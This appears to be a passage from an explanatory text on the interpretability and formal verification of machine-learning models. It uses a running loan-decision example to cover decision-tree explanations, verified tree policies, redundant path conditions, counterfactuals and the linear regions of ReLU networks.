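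Even these intervals are too optimistic if the same records were used to choose the cells. With 400 people in A, a program can try up to 399 income thresholds and keep the one that looks best. Some threshold would appear to help even if income had nothing to do with repayment. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured this effect on simulated data by computing ordinary 90 per cent intervals for the average outcome in a region that a regression tree had chosen. The true average fell inside 91.0 per cent of the intervals when the data contained a strong pattern, but inside only 35.8 per cent when there was no pattern and the choice of region reflected only chance.

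In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) proposed an "honest" approach, which uses one sample to choose the cells and another to estimate what happens inside them. They developed it to find which groups of people benefit most from a treatment, and in their simulations the confidence intervals contained the true effect as often as they should. The lender could choose the cells with 500 of the records and measure errors with the other 500. That would leave only about 50 people from B to measure its error rate, so the margin would widen from 9 points to 13, but the search would no longer bias the estimate.

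The cells may be worse because the program has fewer cases to learn from. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 200 cases and 20 features. Using more cases to choose the cells brought the cells closer to the true groups but widened the intervals. Sometimes a cell contained no cases from the second sample, so there was nothing to measure.

Another option is to use every record both to choose the cells and to compute their intervals, then correct the intervals for the search, as *Tree-Values* (2021) does for CART. This gives the best cells, but the intervals can be extremely wide when CART chose a split by a narrow margin. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, adding random noise to CART's choice of splits gave narrower intervals than splitting the sample did, for cells of the same quality. These corrections assume that the noise in the outcome is bell-shaped and of a known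 size, while splitting the sample requires only that the records be independent.

### Trees that control machines

Checking cells becomes more useful when a model acts repeatedly, because one bad decision can lead to a failure many steps later. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Programs usually learn policies by trial and error, and the best ones are often neural networks. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate such a network, giving the most weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm.

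For a simplified version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes (splits and leaves together) that played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then wrote the tree and the motion of the ball as a set of linear conditions and used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, to check whether the paddle could ever miss. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle sometimes moved back and forth and let it past. They added one test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region, then ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

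They also measured how far the inputs to a 769-node tree for the original Atari game could change before the tree's action changed. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five situations. On a neural network trained for the same game, a leading verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Bastani and colleagues also checked a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with a simplified model of the motion. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) covers many more steps. Its program starts with a box containing every permitted starting state. The tree's cells cut this box into pieces, each containing states that lead to the same action. For each piece, the program computes a new box large enough to contain every state that could come next, then repeats the procedure.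 If no box leaves the safe region, the policy is proven safe for that number of steps. The check can fail even when the policy is safe, because the boxes can be slightly too large.

The results show that ordinary testing can guarantee little. König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER's method, and none passed the check for 200 steps. Simulations found real failures in 20 of them. One tree had scored almost perfectly in tests and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random starts would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure in that tree.

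When a check fails, VESPA traces the failure back to earlier states and trains the tree further from those states. The trees in this experiment had up to seven levels of splits. A typical check took about three minutes for the pole task and 23 seconds for a second task, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley.

| Task | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
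| Balance the pole | Safe for 64 steps on average | Safe for at least 93 steps on average |
| Drive the car out of the valley within 200 steps | None of 12 trees proved to succeed from every start | 53 of 60 runs ended with such a proof |

The check didn't prove any tree safe for all 200 steps of the pole task, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average score on that task also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. For the car, the same procedure without the traced failures succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so knowing where the tree fails helped, but much of the improvement came from further training and repeated checks. The extra training can change any split in the tree, whereas the fix to the Pong tree changed the action in one region.

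A computer can check trees that people can't read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can't work through the decisions of VIPER's larger trees, although a program can always list their rules. Sometimes a much smaller tree is nearly as good. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) cut the size of a given tree by 90 per cent for a problem with 1.5 million states and lost only 1 per cent of the best possible performance.

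### Why ensembles and networks are harder to check

A program can find the smallest change to an input that would alter a single tree's prediction by measuring the distance to the box of each leaf with a different prediction. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so its prediction depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. A change that raises one tree's output may lower another's, and the program may have to consider a vast number of combinations. The problem is NP-complete for ensembles in general, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) notes that it remains so even if each tree has only one split. The paper also identifies a restricted class of ensembles that a program can check in polynomial time.

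Some properties of a tree ensemble can be checked one tree at a time, which can be much faster than checking the whole ensemble. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, examined ensembles that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. They were trained on four measurements at 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. One rule was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. If every tree obeys this rule, so does their sum. For an ensemble of 100 trees trained to obey it, checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total, while checking the whole ensemble at once took 480 seconds. A sum can obey the rule even if some of its trees don't, so a tree that fails the check doesn't prove that the ensemble breaks the rule.

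The other rules set limits. For example, the model must not predict sliding where the groundwater is more than five metres deep. An ensemble trained without restrictions was 82.5 per cent accurate and broke all four rules. Forcing its predictions to change in the required direction as each of three measurements changed made it obey the rule about shaking but none of the others, and accuracy fell to 69.3 per cent. One of the remaining violations concerned sites with weak shaking far from any river bank or similar drop. Only four sites in the records fit that description, and the ground had not slid at any of them, so the mistake would barely affect an accuracy score. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so some of the lost accuracy may have depended on patterns peculiar to Christchurch.

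Neural networks pose a similar problem on a larger scale. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and 50 neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. The best verification programs avoid listing them by computing bounds on the output over a large region and dividing the region only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question. This works for some networks and properties, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking monotonicity on an arbitrary network is as hard as proving that small changes to an input can't alter the prediction.

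It takes less computation to fit a tree to the black box and look for violations in the tree. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a program that does this and retrains the tree when it approximates the black box too poorly. A violation found in the tree is real if it also occurs in the black box, but finding none in the tree does not prove that the black box has none.

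*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used imitation trees to study teams of simulated drones controlled by neural networks. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 leaves and chose the same action as its network 97.9 per cent of the time. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a collision risk below 1 per cent. Checking the requirements took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

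The proof does not apply to the networks. Tree and network disagree on 2.1 per cent of decisions, and a flight can last 200 steps. In the worst case, every disagreement could cause a collision, so the upper limit on the risk is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In 10,000 simulated flights, the networks collided 0.2 per cent of the time, close to the 0.3 per cent calculated for the trees, but this result doesn't prove a limit on their risk. Letting the trees fly the drones would avoid this problem, although the calculation for the trees also relies on sampled estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

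## The reason for a single prediction

Applicants who are turned down for a loan may want to know why. If the lender used a decision tree, the usual answer is the path their application took through the tree. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, note that people have assumed for at least two decades that the path explains the prediction, and that this is part of why they consider trees interpretable.

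Suppose an applicant in cell B of the three-cell loan tree has a debt ratio of 0.3 and a missed payment. The path to "default" is "debt ratio at most 0.4, missed payment", and the tree tested both conditions. The missed payment is enough by itself, because if the debt ratio had been above 0.4, the applicant would have been in cell A, where the prediction is also default. Someone who reads the path could easily conclude, wrongly, that having little debt counted against the applicant.

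### Conditions that are enough

A sufficient reason is a set of conditions that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are, and that contains no condition it could do without. Much of the literature calls it an abductive explanation. For an applicant v with prediction c, a set S of features is enough if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

S is a sufficient reason if it is enough and no smaller set inside it is.

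The applicant in B has one sufficient reason, the missed payment. Someone with a debt ratio of 0.5 and a missed payment has two, because either one alone would lead to "default". This person's path is "debt ratio above 0.4", which gives only the debt ratio as a reason. The equally good tree that tests for missed payments first gives only the missed payment.

The formula holds each feature at the applicant's exact value. Izza and colleagues prefer to take the conditions from the path, because these cover everyone in the cell. One of their examples is a tree that predicts reoffending. For a person aged 25 with two prior offences and no juvenile record, the path tests all three features, but the juvenile record makes no difference, so the reason can omit it. The path's conditions on the other two features give the reason "two or three prior offences, aged at most 25", which is more useful than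 "exactly two prior offences, aged exactly 25".

### How common redundant conditions are

Suppose a tree must predict default whenever an applicant shows at least one of ten warning signs. Whatever order it tests them in, it must keep testing until it finds a sign that is present or runs out of signs, so the tree is one long chain of tests. An applicant whose only warning sign is tested last has a path of ten conditions, nine of them about absent signs, even though the one present sign is enough to predict default.

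Izza and colleagues prove that a path can contain unnecessary conditions, however many features there are. If the class is 1 whenever at least one of m features is true, every exact tree has a path of m conditions, only one of which is needed to determine the class. This includes the smallest exact tree, so a better search can't avoid the problem. Changing the order of the tests only changes which inputs follow that path. The three-cell loan tree is the case where m is 2 and the features are high debt and a missed payment.

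Izza and colleagues also examined four published trees from GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, with between five and nine leaves each. Overall, 18 of the 29 paths contained a redundant condition, with the share ranging from 55 to 75 per cent depending on the tree. One of the trees classifies games of noughts and crosses by which squares hold an X. Its longest path tests the centre and all four corners, and applies when only the two right-hand corners of those five squares hold an X. Izza and colleagues tried all eight combinations for the other three tested squares and the prediction never changed, so two of the path's five conditions were enough.

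That path is an extreme case. On average, about a third of the features on the redundant paths in these four trees were superfluous, so a more typical change would be from three conditions to two. The redundant paths also covered a smaller share of the possible inputs, between 37 and 48 per cent.

Trees from other programs have the same problem. Izza and colleagues tested two of these programs on 67 datasets and found that, on average, 32 per cent of paths were redundant with one and 47 per cent with the other. The gap between a path's length and the number of features needed can be much larger in deep trees. In a tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, but five or six features were enough to explain the prediction. Part of that difference is because deep trees often test the same feature several times.

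### Removing the redundant conditions

Finding a sufficient reason takes one pass through the conditions on the path:

1. Drop a condition.
2. Go down the tree again from the root. At a test on a feature that still has a condition, follow only the branches that agree with it. At any other test, follow every branch.
3. If this reaches a leaf with a different prediction, put the condition back. Otherwise leave it out.
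4. Repeat with the next condition.

For the applicant in B, the program first drops "debt ratio at most 0.4". Leaves A and B are now reachable, and both predict default, so the condition stays out. The program then drops "missed payment", which makes C reachable too. C predicts "repay", so the program puts that condition back. One pass is enough because dropping more conditions can only make more leaves reachable, so a condition that was needed earlier is still needed later.

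The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. For one of the two programs, learning a tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from a whole tree took 0.06 seconds. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses the same check on the remaining leaves and extends the result to groups of trees that decide by majority vote. It first converts the group into one equivalent tree, which can take far longer.

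The reason a program returns can depend on the order in which it drops conditions. For the applicant with high debt and a missed payment, a program that starts from all the features will keep whichever of the two it tries to drop last. Reasons can also differ in length. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees in which an input has exactly two sufficient reasons, one made up of the first n features and the other of the remaining p. With n = 3 and p = 10, the program could return ten conditions when three would be enough. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard, even for a single tree.

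### Why a change in A affects the reasons in B

The four-cell tree splits A at an income of 50,000, so people with high debt and high incomes get "repay". B is unchanged, and everyone there still gets "default", but a missed payment alone no longer guarantees that prediction.

| Applicant in B | Sufficient reasons with three cells | Sufficient reasons with four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Income 60,000 | Missed payment | Missed payment and debt ratio at most 0.4 |
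| Income 40,000 | Missed payment | Missed payment and debt ratio at most 0.4; or missed payment and income below 50,000 |

One reason for the prediction for the lower-income applicant involves income, even though the path to B doesn't test income. Izza and colleagues consider only reasons that use features on the path.

The prediction depends only on B, but the claim that a missed payment is enough for this prediction covers everyone who has missed a payment, including people in A. Splitting A made that claim false, since 30 of the people who now get "repay" have missed a payment. The full path to B remains a valid justification as long as B stays the same, but its shortest form may become invalid. A lender that sends applicants the short version has to compute it again after any change to the tree.

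### One formula for the whole tree

A program can also simplify the whole tree at once instead of shortening one path at a time. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) rewrite a tree as a minimal list of alternatives, each enough for the prediction. The three-cell loan tree becomes "default if the debt ratio is above 0.4 or there is a missed payment". No alternative contains a redundant condition. This list may leave out some sufficient reasons, so they also describe a longer form that includes them all.

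The formula doesn't include the order of tests, so trees that always make the same predictions get the same formula. Merging these trees greatly shrinks some Rashomon sets. On the COMPAS rearrest data, McTavish and colleagues found about 12,800 near-best trees on average, but only about 2,100 of them differed in their predictions. On a coupon dataset, only 55 of 666 trees differed.

The formula also helps when information is missing. If the lender knows that an applicant has missed a payment but doesn't know the debt ratio, the lender can't complete the tree's first test, which uses that ratio. The formula shows that the prediction is "default" whatever the ratio is.

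Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that simplifying the whole tree can take exponential time and memory. They prove that programs can answer the same questions in polynomial time by working directly on the tree. McTavish and colleagues expect their method to be fast when a tree has few leaves, so the objection matters mainly for trees that are too large to read.

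### What would have changed the prediction

A refused applicant may care less about why the tree predicted "default" than about what would have changed the prediction to "repay". A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed and all others stayed the same. Like a sufficient reason, it contains no unnecessary features. In the three-cell tree, the contrastive explanation for someone with a debt ratio of 0.3 and a missed payment is the payment record. For someone with a debt ratio of 0.5 and a missed payment, it is both features together, because changing only one would leave the prediction at "default".

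Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If it didn't, the applicant could change the prediction while keeping a set of conditions that guarantees it, which is impossible. A program can therefore work out all the sufficient reasons from the contrastive explanations, which are easy to find. For each leaf with a different prediction, the program lists the applicant's features that conflict with that leaf's conditions. It then discards any list that contains a shorter one. There are never more contrastive explanations than leaves, but the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

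### Searching the leaves for the nearest counterfactual

A contrastive explanation identifies features, and a counterfactual also gives new values for them that would change the prediction. When a tree's leaves are box-shaped, a program can find the nearest counterfactual by checking every leaf with a different prediction. For each leaf, it keeps the values that already satisfy the leaf's conditions and changes the others just enough to satisfy them. It then picks the counterfactual that needs the smallest total change.

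Suppose the lender measures debt as a fraction of income and records a missed payment as 1 and none as 0. An applicant in B has a debt ratio of 0.3, a missed payment and an income of 60,000. Two leaves of the four-cell tree predict "repay".

| Leaf | Change needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| High debt, high income | Raise the debt ratio to just above 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low debt, no missed payment | Remove the missed payment | 1 |

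The nearest counterfactual is to take on more debt. If the lender measured debt in percentage points, that change would be a distance of 10 away, and removing the missed payment would be nearer. Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the units, as it does for prototype cells.

The applicant can't undo a missed payment, so the search should allow only realistic changes. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for this. The tool represents each leaf as a set of linear constraints, and the user can add others, such as that age can't fall or that birthplace can't change. It then finds the closest point in each leaf and reports the distances, so the user can compare options. If the lender specifies that the payment record can't change and the debt ratio can only fall, neither leaf is reachable and ReasonX returns no answer. The applicant at least learns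 that no permitted change would alter the prediction.

Some features can't change independently. Suppose another applicant has no missed payments, an income of 42,000 and a debt ratio of 0.45, which means debt payments of 18,900 a year. If a search treats income and debt ratio as unrelated, the smallest raise in income alone that it can find is 8,000, which reaches the threshold of 50,000. But an extra 5,250 would bring the debt ratio down to 0.4, which already leads to "repay". ReasonX can't express this link directly, because debt ratio times income is not a linear expression. It could handle a tree that used debt payments and income instead, with the slanted split "debt payments − 0.4 × income above 0".

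The user can also leave some of an applicant's features unspecified, or search two trees at once. State and colleagues split a census income dataset in half and trained a tree on each half, as if the model had been retrained on new data. For one 61-year-old, the smallest change that would get the higher income prediction from the first tree was to a capital gain just above $5,095.50. The second tree required more than $5,119, so that change would not have worked there. A larger gain could also fail, because the first tree's favourable range ended at $5,316.50 and the next one began only above $7,055.50.

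Analysts can also use ReasonX on a tree that imitates a black box. On the same census data, its nearest counterfactuals were at an average distance of about 0.07, compared with 0.8 or more for those from DiCE, a tool that generates candidate inputs. But ReasonX measured the distance to the border of the imitation tree, which agreed with the black box on 92 per cent of cases. A change just beyond that border might not alter the black box's answer, so the user still has to test it on the black box.

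ReasonX explains a tree's prediction by giving the whole path through the tree. For the applicant in B, that would include the irrelevant low debt ratio. State and colleagues have not yet tested how well people understand the tool's explanations.

### A different prediction, the same outcome

A counterfactual describes how a change would affect the model's prediction, but the same change may not affect the person's actual chance of repaying. State and colleagues avoid the word "counterfactual" partly for this reason, since in statistics it usually refers to causes. Taking on more debt would switch the first applicant's prediction to "repay", but it would hardly make repayment easier. The tree predicts "repay" for people with high debts and high incomes because most such people in the lender's records repaid. They may have had savings or steady jobs, which the applicant wouldn't acquire by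 borrowing more.

The counterfactual is still accurate about the lender's decision, and applicants could use it to get a loan. If many did, the default rate in that cell would probably rise, because the new people in it would differ from those in the records. To find out which changes prevent default, the lender would need evidence about what happens when people make them, such as from an experiment with debt counselling.

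### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. They add that trees deserve their reputation because programs can quickly compute exact reasons from them. For several other kinds of model, finding such reasons is computationally hard. McTavish, Rudin and colleagues answer that their simplified formula avoids the problem of redundant paths.

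Succinctness is a narrow test of interpretability. The three-cell loan tree fails it because the path to B has a redundant condition. The four-cell tree, in which every condition on every path is necessary, passes but takes longer to read and lets an applicant gain approval by borrowing more. Redundant conditions also don't stop anyone from tracing a prediction, listing the cells or finding where the errors are. Izza and colleagues infer from the limits of human cognition that shorter explanations are easier to understand, but they didn't test this on readers.

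Their results do show that not every condition on a path necessarily matters to the prediction, contrary to a common assumption. In a tree with three leaves, a reader can spot a redundant condition by looking at the other leaves. In a tree with 50, the reader will probably need a program, but anyone can check its answer by going through the leaves that are still reachable without the redundant conditions. The lender could give the applicant the sufficient reason and keep the path in its own files as a record of how the tree reached the prediction.

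## The hidden regions of a neural network

A program can easily find a sufficient reason or a counterfactual in a tree by checking the leaves one by one. Many neural networks also divide their input space into cells and apply one linear formula in each, but the cells aren't listed anywhere. In principle a program could check those too, but there are usually far too many, and their formulas all depend on the same weights.

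### From units to regions

A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) is a common kind of artificial neuron. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. A network with one layer of such units between its inputs and its output computes

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

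where wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and constant of unit j, vⱼ is the weight on its output, and c is a final constant. Unit j switches on or off where wⱼ · x + bⱼ = 0. With two inputs that border is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

Now take all the inputs that turn on the same set S of units. The other units contribute nothing, and those in S pass on their sums unchanged, so

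f(x) = (Σ vⱼwⱼ) · x + (c + Σ vⱼbⱼ), with both sums over the units in S

This is a linear formula, so the network has the same form as a model tree, with a linear model in each cell.

A network with two units can imitate the three-cell loan tree. Let "missed" be 1 or 0, as before, and let

risk score = max(0, debt ratio − 0.4) + max(0, missed − 0.5)

The network predicts default if the score is above 0, which gives every applicant the same prediction as the tree. It has four regions.

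| Units that are on | Who is in the region | People | Formula for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Debt ratio at most 0.4, no missed payment | 500 | 0 |
| Second | Debt ratio at most 0.4, missed payment | 100 | missed − 0.5 |
| First | Debt ratio above 0.4, no missed payment | 300 | debt ratio − 0.4 |
| Both | Debt ratio above 0.4, missed payment | 100 | debt ratio + missed − 0.9 |

These borders line up with the axes because each unit uses only one feature. Units in a trained network normally combine all the features, so their borders slant.

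With two inputs, we can count the regions by adding the units' lines one at a time, assuming that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The tenth line crosses the nine earlier ones at nine points, which cut it into ten pieces. Each piece divides one region in two, so the tenth line adds ten regions. Likewise, the first line adds one region, the second adds two, and so on, so ten lines divide the plane into 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions.

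The same argument works with d inputs. A new hyperplane adds as many regions as there are pieces of it, and counting those pieces is the same problem with one dimension fewer. If R(n, d) is the number of regions for n units, then

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is

R(n, d) = Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to d

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. This is the count for units in general position, meaning that their borders don't line up in any special way, and it is also the maximum. Twenty units on ten inputs give up to 616,666 regions. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every combination of on and off occurs somewhere.

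### What depth adds

In a network with several layers, the second layer receives the first layer's outputs, which are linear functions of x inside any one region of the first layer. A second-layer unit therefore also has a flat border inside each of these regions, and the border bends where it crosses into a region with a different formula. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the inputs that share one on–off pattern across the whole network still form a convex region with flat sides. Neighbouring regions occasionally have the same formula, for instance when a whole later layer is off, so there can be fewer formulas than regions.

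Depth can greatly increase the maximum number of regions. Two units are enough to compute

2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If the output goes into a second copy of the same layer, the result has two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Ten such layers contain 20 units and produce 1,024 straight pieces. A single layer of 20 units on one input can produce only 21.

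Several groups, including Montúfar and colleagues (2014), have published bounds on the maximum number of regions a network can have. According to Hanin and Rolnick, most of these are lower bounds, which prove that some choice of weights gives at least a given number of regions. Training may never find such weights.

Hanin and Rolnick instead studied the number of regions in typical networks. They prove that, for random weights and under some conditions on the slopes and constants, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

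(T × number of units)^d / d!

if there are at least as many units as inputs. T is a constant that depends on those conditions. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. A unit adds many regions only if its weighted sum crosses the unit's threshold again and again, and that takes very steep or very well coordinated slopes, which random weights seldom have.

Training didn't change the number of regions much in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. For a network with three layers of 32 units and two inputs, the theory suggests about 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions. They trained this network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The count rose as the network memorised more, but only to a small multiple of its starting value. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines and flat slices through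 the space of images. These counts also stayed close to the prediction.

These counts are small only compared with the maximum. A partition with 4,608 cells is already far too big to read, and it has only two inputs. The digit images have 784 pixels, and when inputs outnumber units, the theorem's bound becomes 2 to the power of the number of units, or about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 units. A slice through the space can therefore cross few regions even when the whole space contains an enormous number.

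### Are neural networks decision trees?

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) turns these regions into the leaves of a tree. The root tests whether the first unit is on, the next level tests the second unit, and so on through the network. Each test compares a weighted sum of the original inputs with a threshold, as an oblique split does. For units in later layers, the weights depend on the branch, because the states of earlier units determine which sums reach the later ones. Each leaf holds the linear formula for its on–off pattern. The loan network becomes a tree that tests the debt ratio and then, on both branches, the payment record.

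The tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every possible input. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves this for networks that pass information in one direction only. The equivalence holds for any unit whose response consists of straight pieces. Many current networks use smooth units instead, and Aytekin notes that an exact tree for those would be infinitely wide.

Except for toy networks, the tree is far too large to read. Aytekin could prune the tree for a toy network that learned y = x² from 16 leaves to five, which is few enough to read, but a network with 64 filters in its first layer already gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The tree therefore doesn't justify the conclusion in the first version of Aytekin's paper that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the black-box view of them is obsolete.

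Most readers could not follow even a single path. For the digit network with 96 units, a full path contains 96 tests, each with up to 784 weights, for about 75,000 numbers in all. By comparison, the path to cell B in the loan tree contains two tests and one threshold in total.

A program can keep the tree to a manageable size by leaving out branches that no data reach. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present RENTT, which records the on–off pattern of every training case and builds only the matching branches. On three small datasets, its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units raised to the power of 1.3 to 1.5. They extrapolate that, for a network with 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while an earlier exact method would take about 6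 × 10⁴⁹ years.

The smaller tree has at most one leaf per training pattern, but a new case with a different pattern needs a new branch. Each test still uses a weighted sum of many features. Monke and colleagues call their trees "possibly too complex to understand" and use them mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output. A program can compute exactly with the converted tree, but people still need a summary of it.

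### What makes a cell useful to a reader

The loan tree and the networks all have cells, so cells alone don't make a model readable. Cells help a reader if there are few of them and each has a short description, enough data to check its predictions, and parameters that it doesn't share with the others. The table applies these conditions to the loan tree and to two networks with one hidden layer each, assuming the lender has 1,000 records in each case.

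| | Loan tree | Ten units, two inputs | Twenty units, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3 | Up to 56 | Up to 616,666 |
| Description of one cell | One or two tests of single features | Up to 10 weighted sums of 2 features | Up to 20 weighted sums of 10 features |
| Data in the cells | At least 100 people in each | About 18 people on average, if all 56 exist | At least 99.8 per cent of cells empty, if all exist |
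| Numbers in the local formulas | 3 | 168 | About 6.8 million |
| Adjustable numbers that produce them | 3 for the predictions, separate from the splits | 41, shared | 241, shared |

The empty cells are another case of the curse of dimensionality. An empty cell still has a formula, but the lender has no records from that cell to test it against.

The last two rows show why it is hard to change a network's formula in one region without changing it in others. In the larger network, 241 numbers determine 6.8 million coefficients, so the formulas can't vary independently. The two-unit loan network has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the lender thinks the score is too low for the 100 people in cell B, who have little debt and a missed payment, and doubles the weight on the second unit's output. Their score rises from 0.5 to 1. But the second unit is also on for the 100 people with high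 debt and a missed payment, so their scores rise by 0.5 as well. No change to the output weights or the final constant can raise the score in B alone. If a tree gave each cell its own default rate, the lender could change the rate for B without affecting the other cells.

With ten units on two inputs, the other nine lines cut each unit's line into ten pieces, and each piece borders a different region on the side where the unit is on. Changing the unit's output weight therefore alters the formula in at least ten of the 56 regions, and in as many as 46 if the other lines all cross one another on that side. Changing one of the unit's incoming weights also alters these formulas, and it tilts the line, which moves some inputs into different regions. In a deeper network, it can also shift the borders of units in every later layer.

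Sharing also has advantages. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee design networks equivalent to oblique trees and count the sharing as a strength, because M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. A network can also apply what it learned in one region to others that contained little or no training data. A tree with a separate constant in each leaf can't do that, which is one reason networks perform better on images and text.

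### Reading a network region by region

A program can easily find the formula that a network applies to any single input by running the network, noting which units are on, and multiplying out the weights. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses this formula to list the features that most influence a prediction, and also gives the region where the formula holds. It describes the region with two inequalities for each hidden neuron, although for a ReLU unit one of the two is always true. Monke and colleagues describe similar work by Sudjianto and colleagues (2020), who plot the regions and use the regions' formulas to measure feature importance.

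Such a formula is exact, but it may hold only for a very small region. In the loan network, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.39 and no missed payment is in the region where the score is always 0. The formula correctly gives debt a coefficient of zero there, but raising the ratio by 0.02 would move the applicant into another region and change the prediction to "default". In a network with thousands of regions, the reader would need to know how far away the nearest borders are and what lies beyond them.

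In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues studied groups of neighbouring regions in larger networks. (A polytope is a shape with flat sides.) They wanted an alternative to describing networks by their neurons, since a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles in one image classifier. Researchers had done better with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But when Black and colleagues scaled up all the activity in one layer by the same factor, which leaves its direction unchanged, the network reclassified a cougar as a cheetah. The stronger activity had turned some later units on or off, which moved it into regions with different formulas.

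Black and colleagues gave each region a code of ones and zeros that records which units are on. Regions that share a border differ in one unit, so their formulas are usually similar. The researchers therefore proposed that a group of nearby regions might correspond to one meaning, and tested this on the image classifier and on GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

Most clusters of similar activity had a single recognisable meaning, such as one kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Clustering the codes also gave groups with a single meaning. However, the directions that Black and colleagues extracted from the same networks mostly had a single meaning too, which weakens this evidence for regions.

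The borders gave clearer evidence. If regions reflect meaning, borders should be more densely packed between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues found a small difference of this kind in the trained classifier, which grew in the later layers, but none in an untrained one. They also expected the predicted class to change wherever an increase or decrease in activity crossed a dense band of borders. They found dense bands when they reduced the activity, but when they increased it, the class often changed where borders were sparse. They are not sure whether the approach is worth its extra complexity.

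An older method clusters the network's activity into a few groups instead of using the exact regions. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) collects hidden neurons that behave alike into sets, then clusters the cases by the activity in each set. A surrogate tree predicts the class from the cluster labels. The only demonstration used 2,310 small image patches in seven classes, and the two models were 96 and 94 per cent accurate. Models with those accuracies could still disagree on up to 10 per cent of cases. The program assigns new cases to clusters with random forests, which are large ensembles of trees, so a reader can follow the final tree but cannot easily follow how its inputs were produced.

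Researchers still use clusters of this sort, though not always for people to read. In a short preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, a tool for reading out the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. To improve the fit, they cluster the activity at each layer and fit a separate linear map to each cluster. They then combine the maps into one for the whole layer, mostly by discarding clusters that gave poor results, so the finished lens no longer divides the activity into regions. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

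### Designing networks with more local parts

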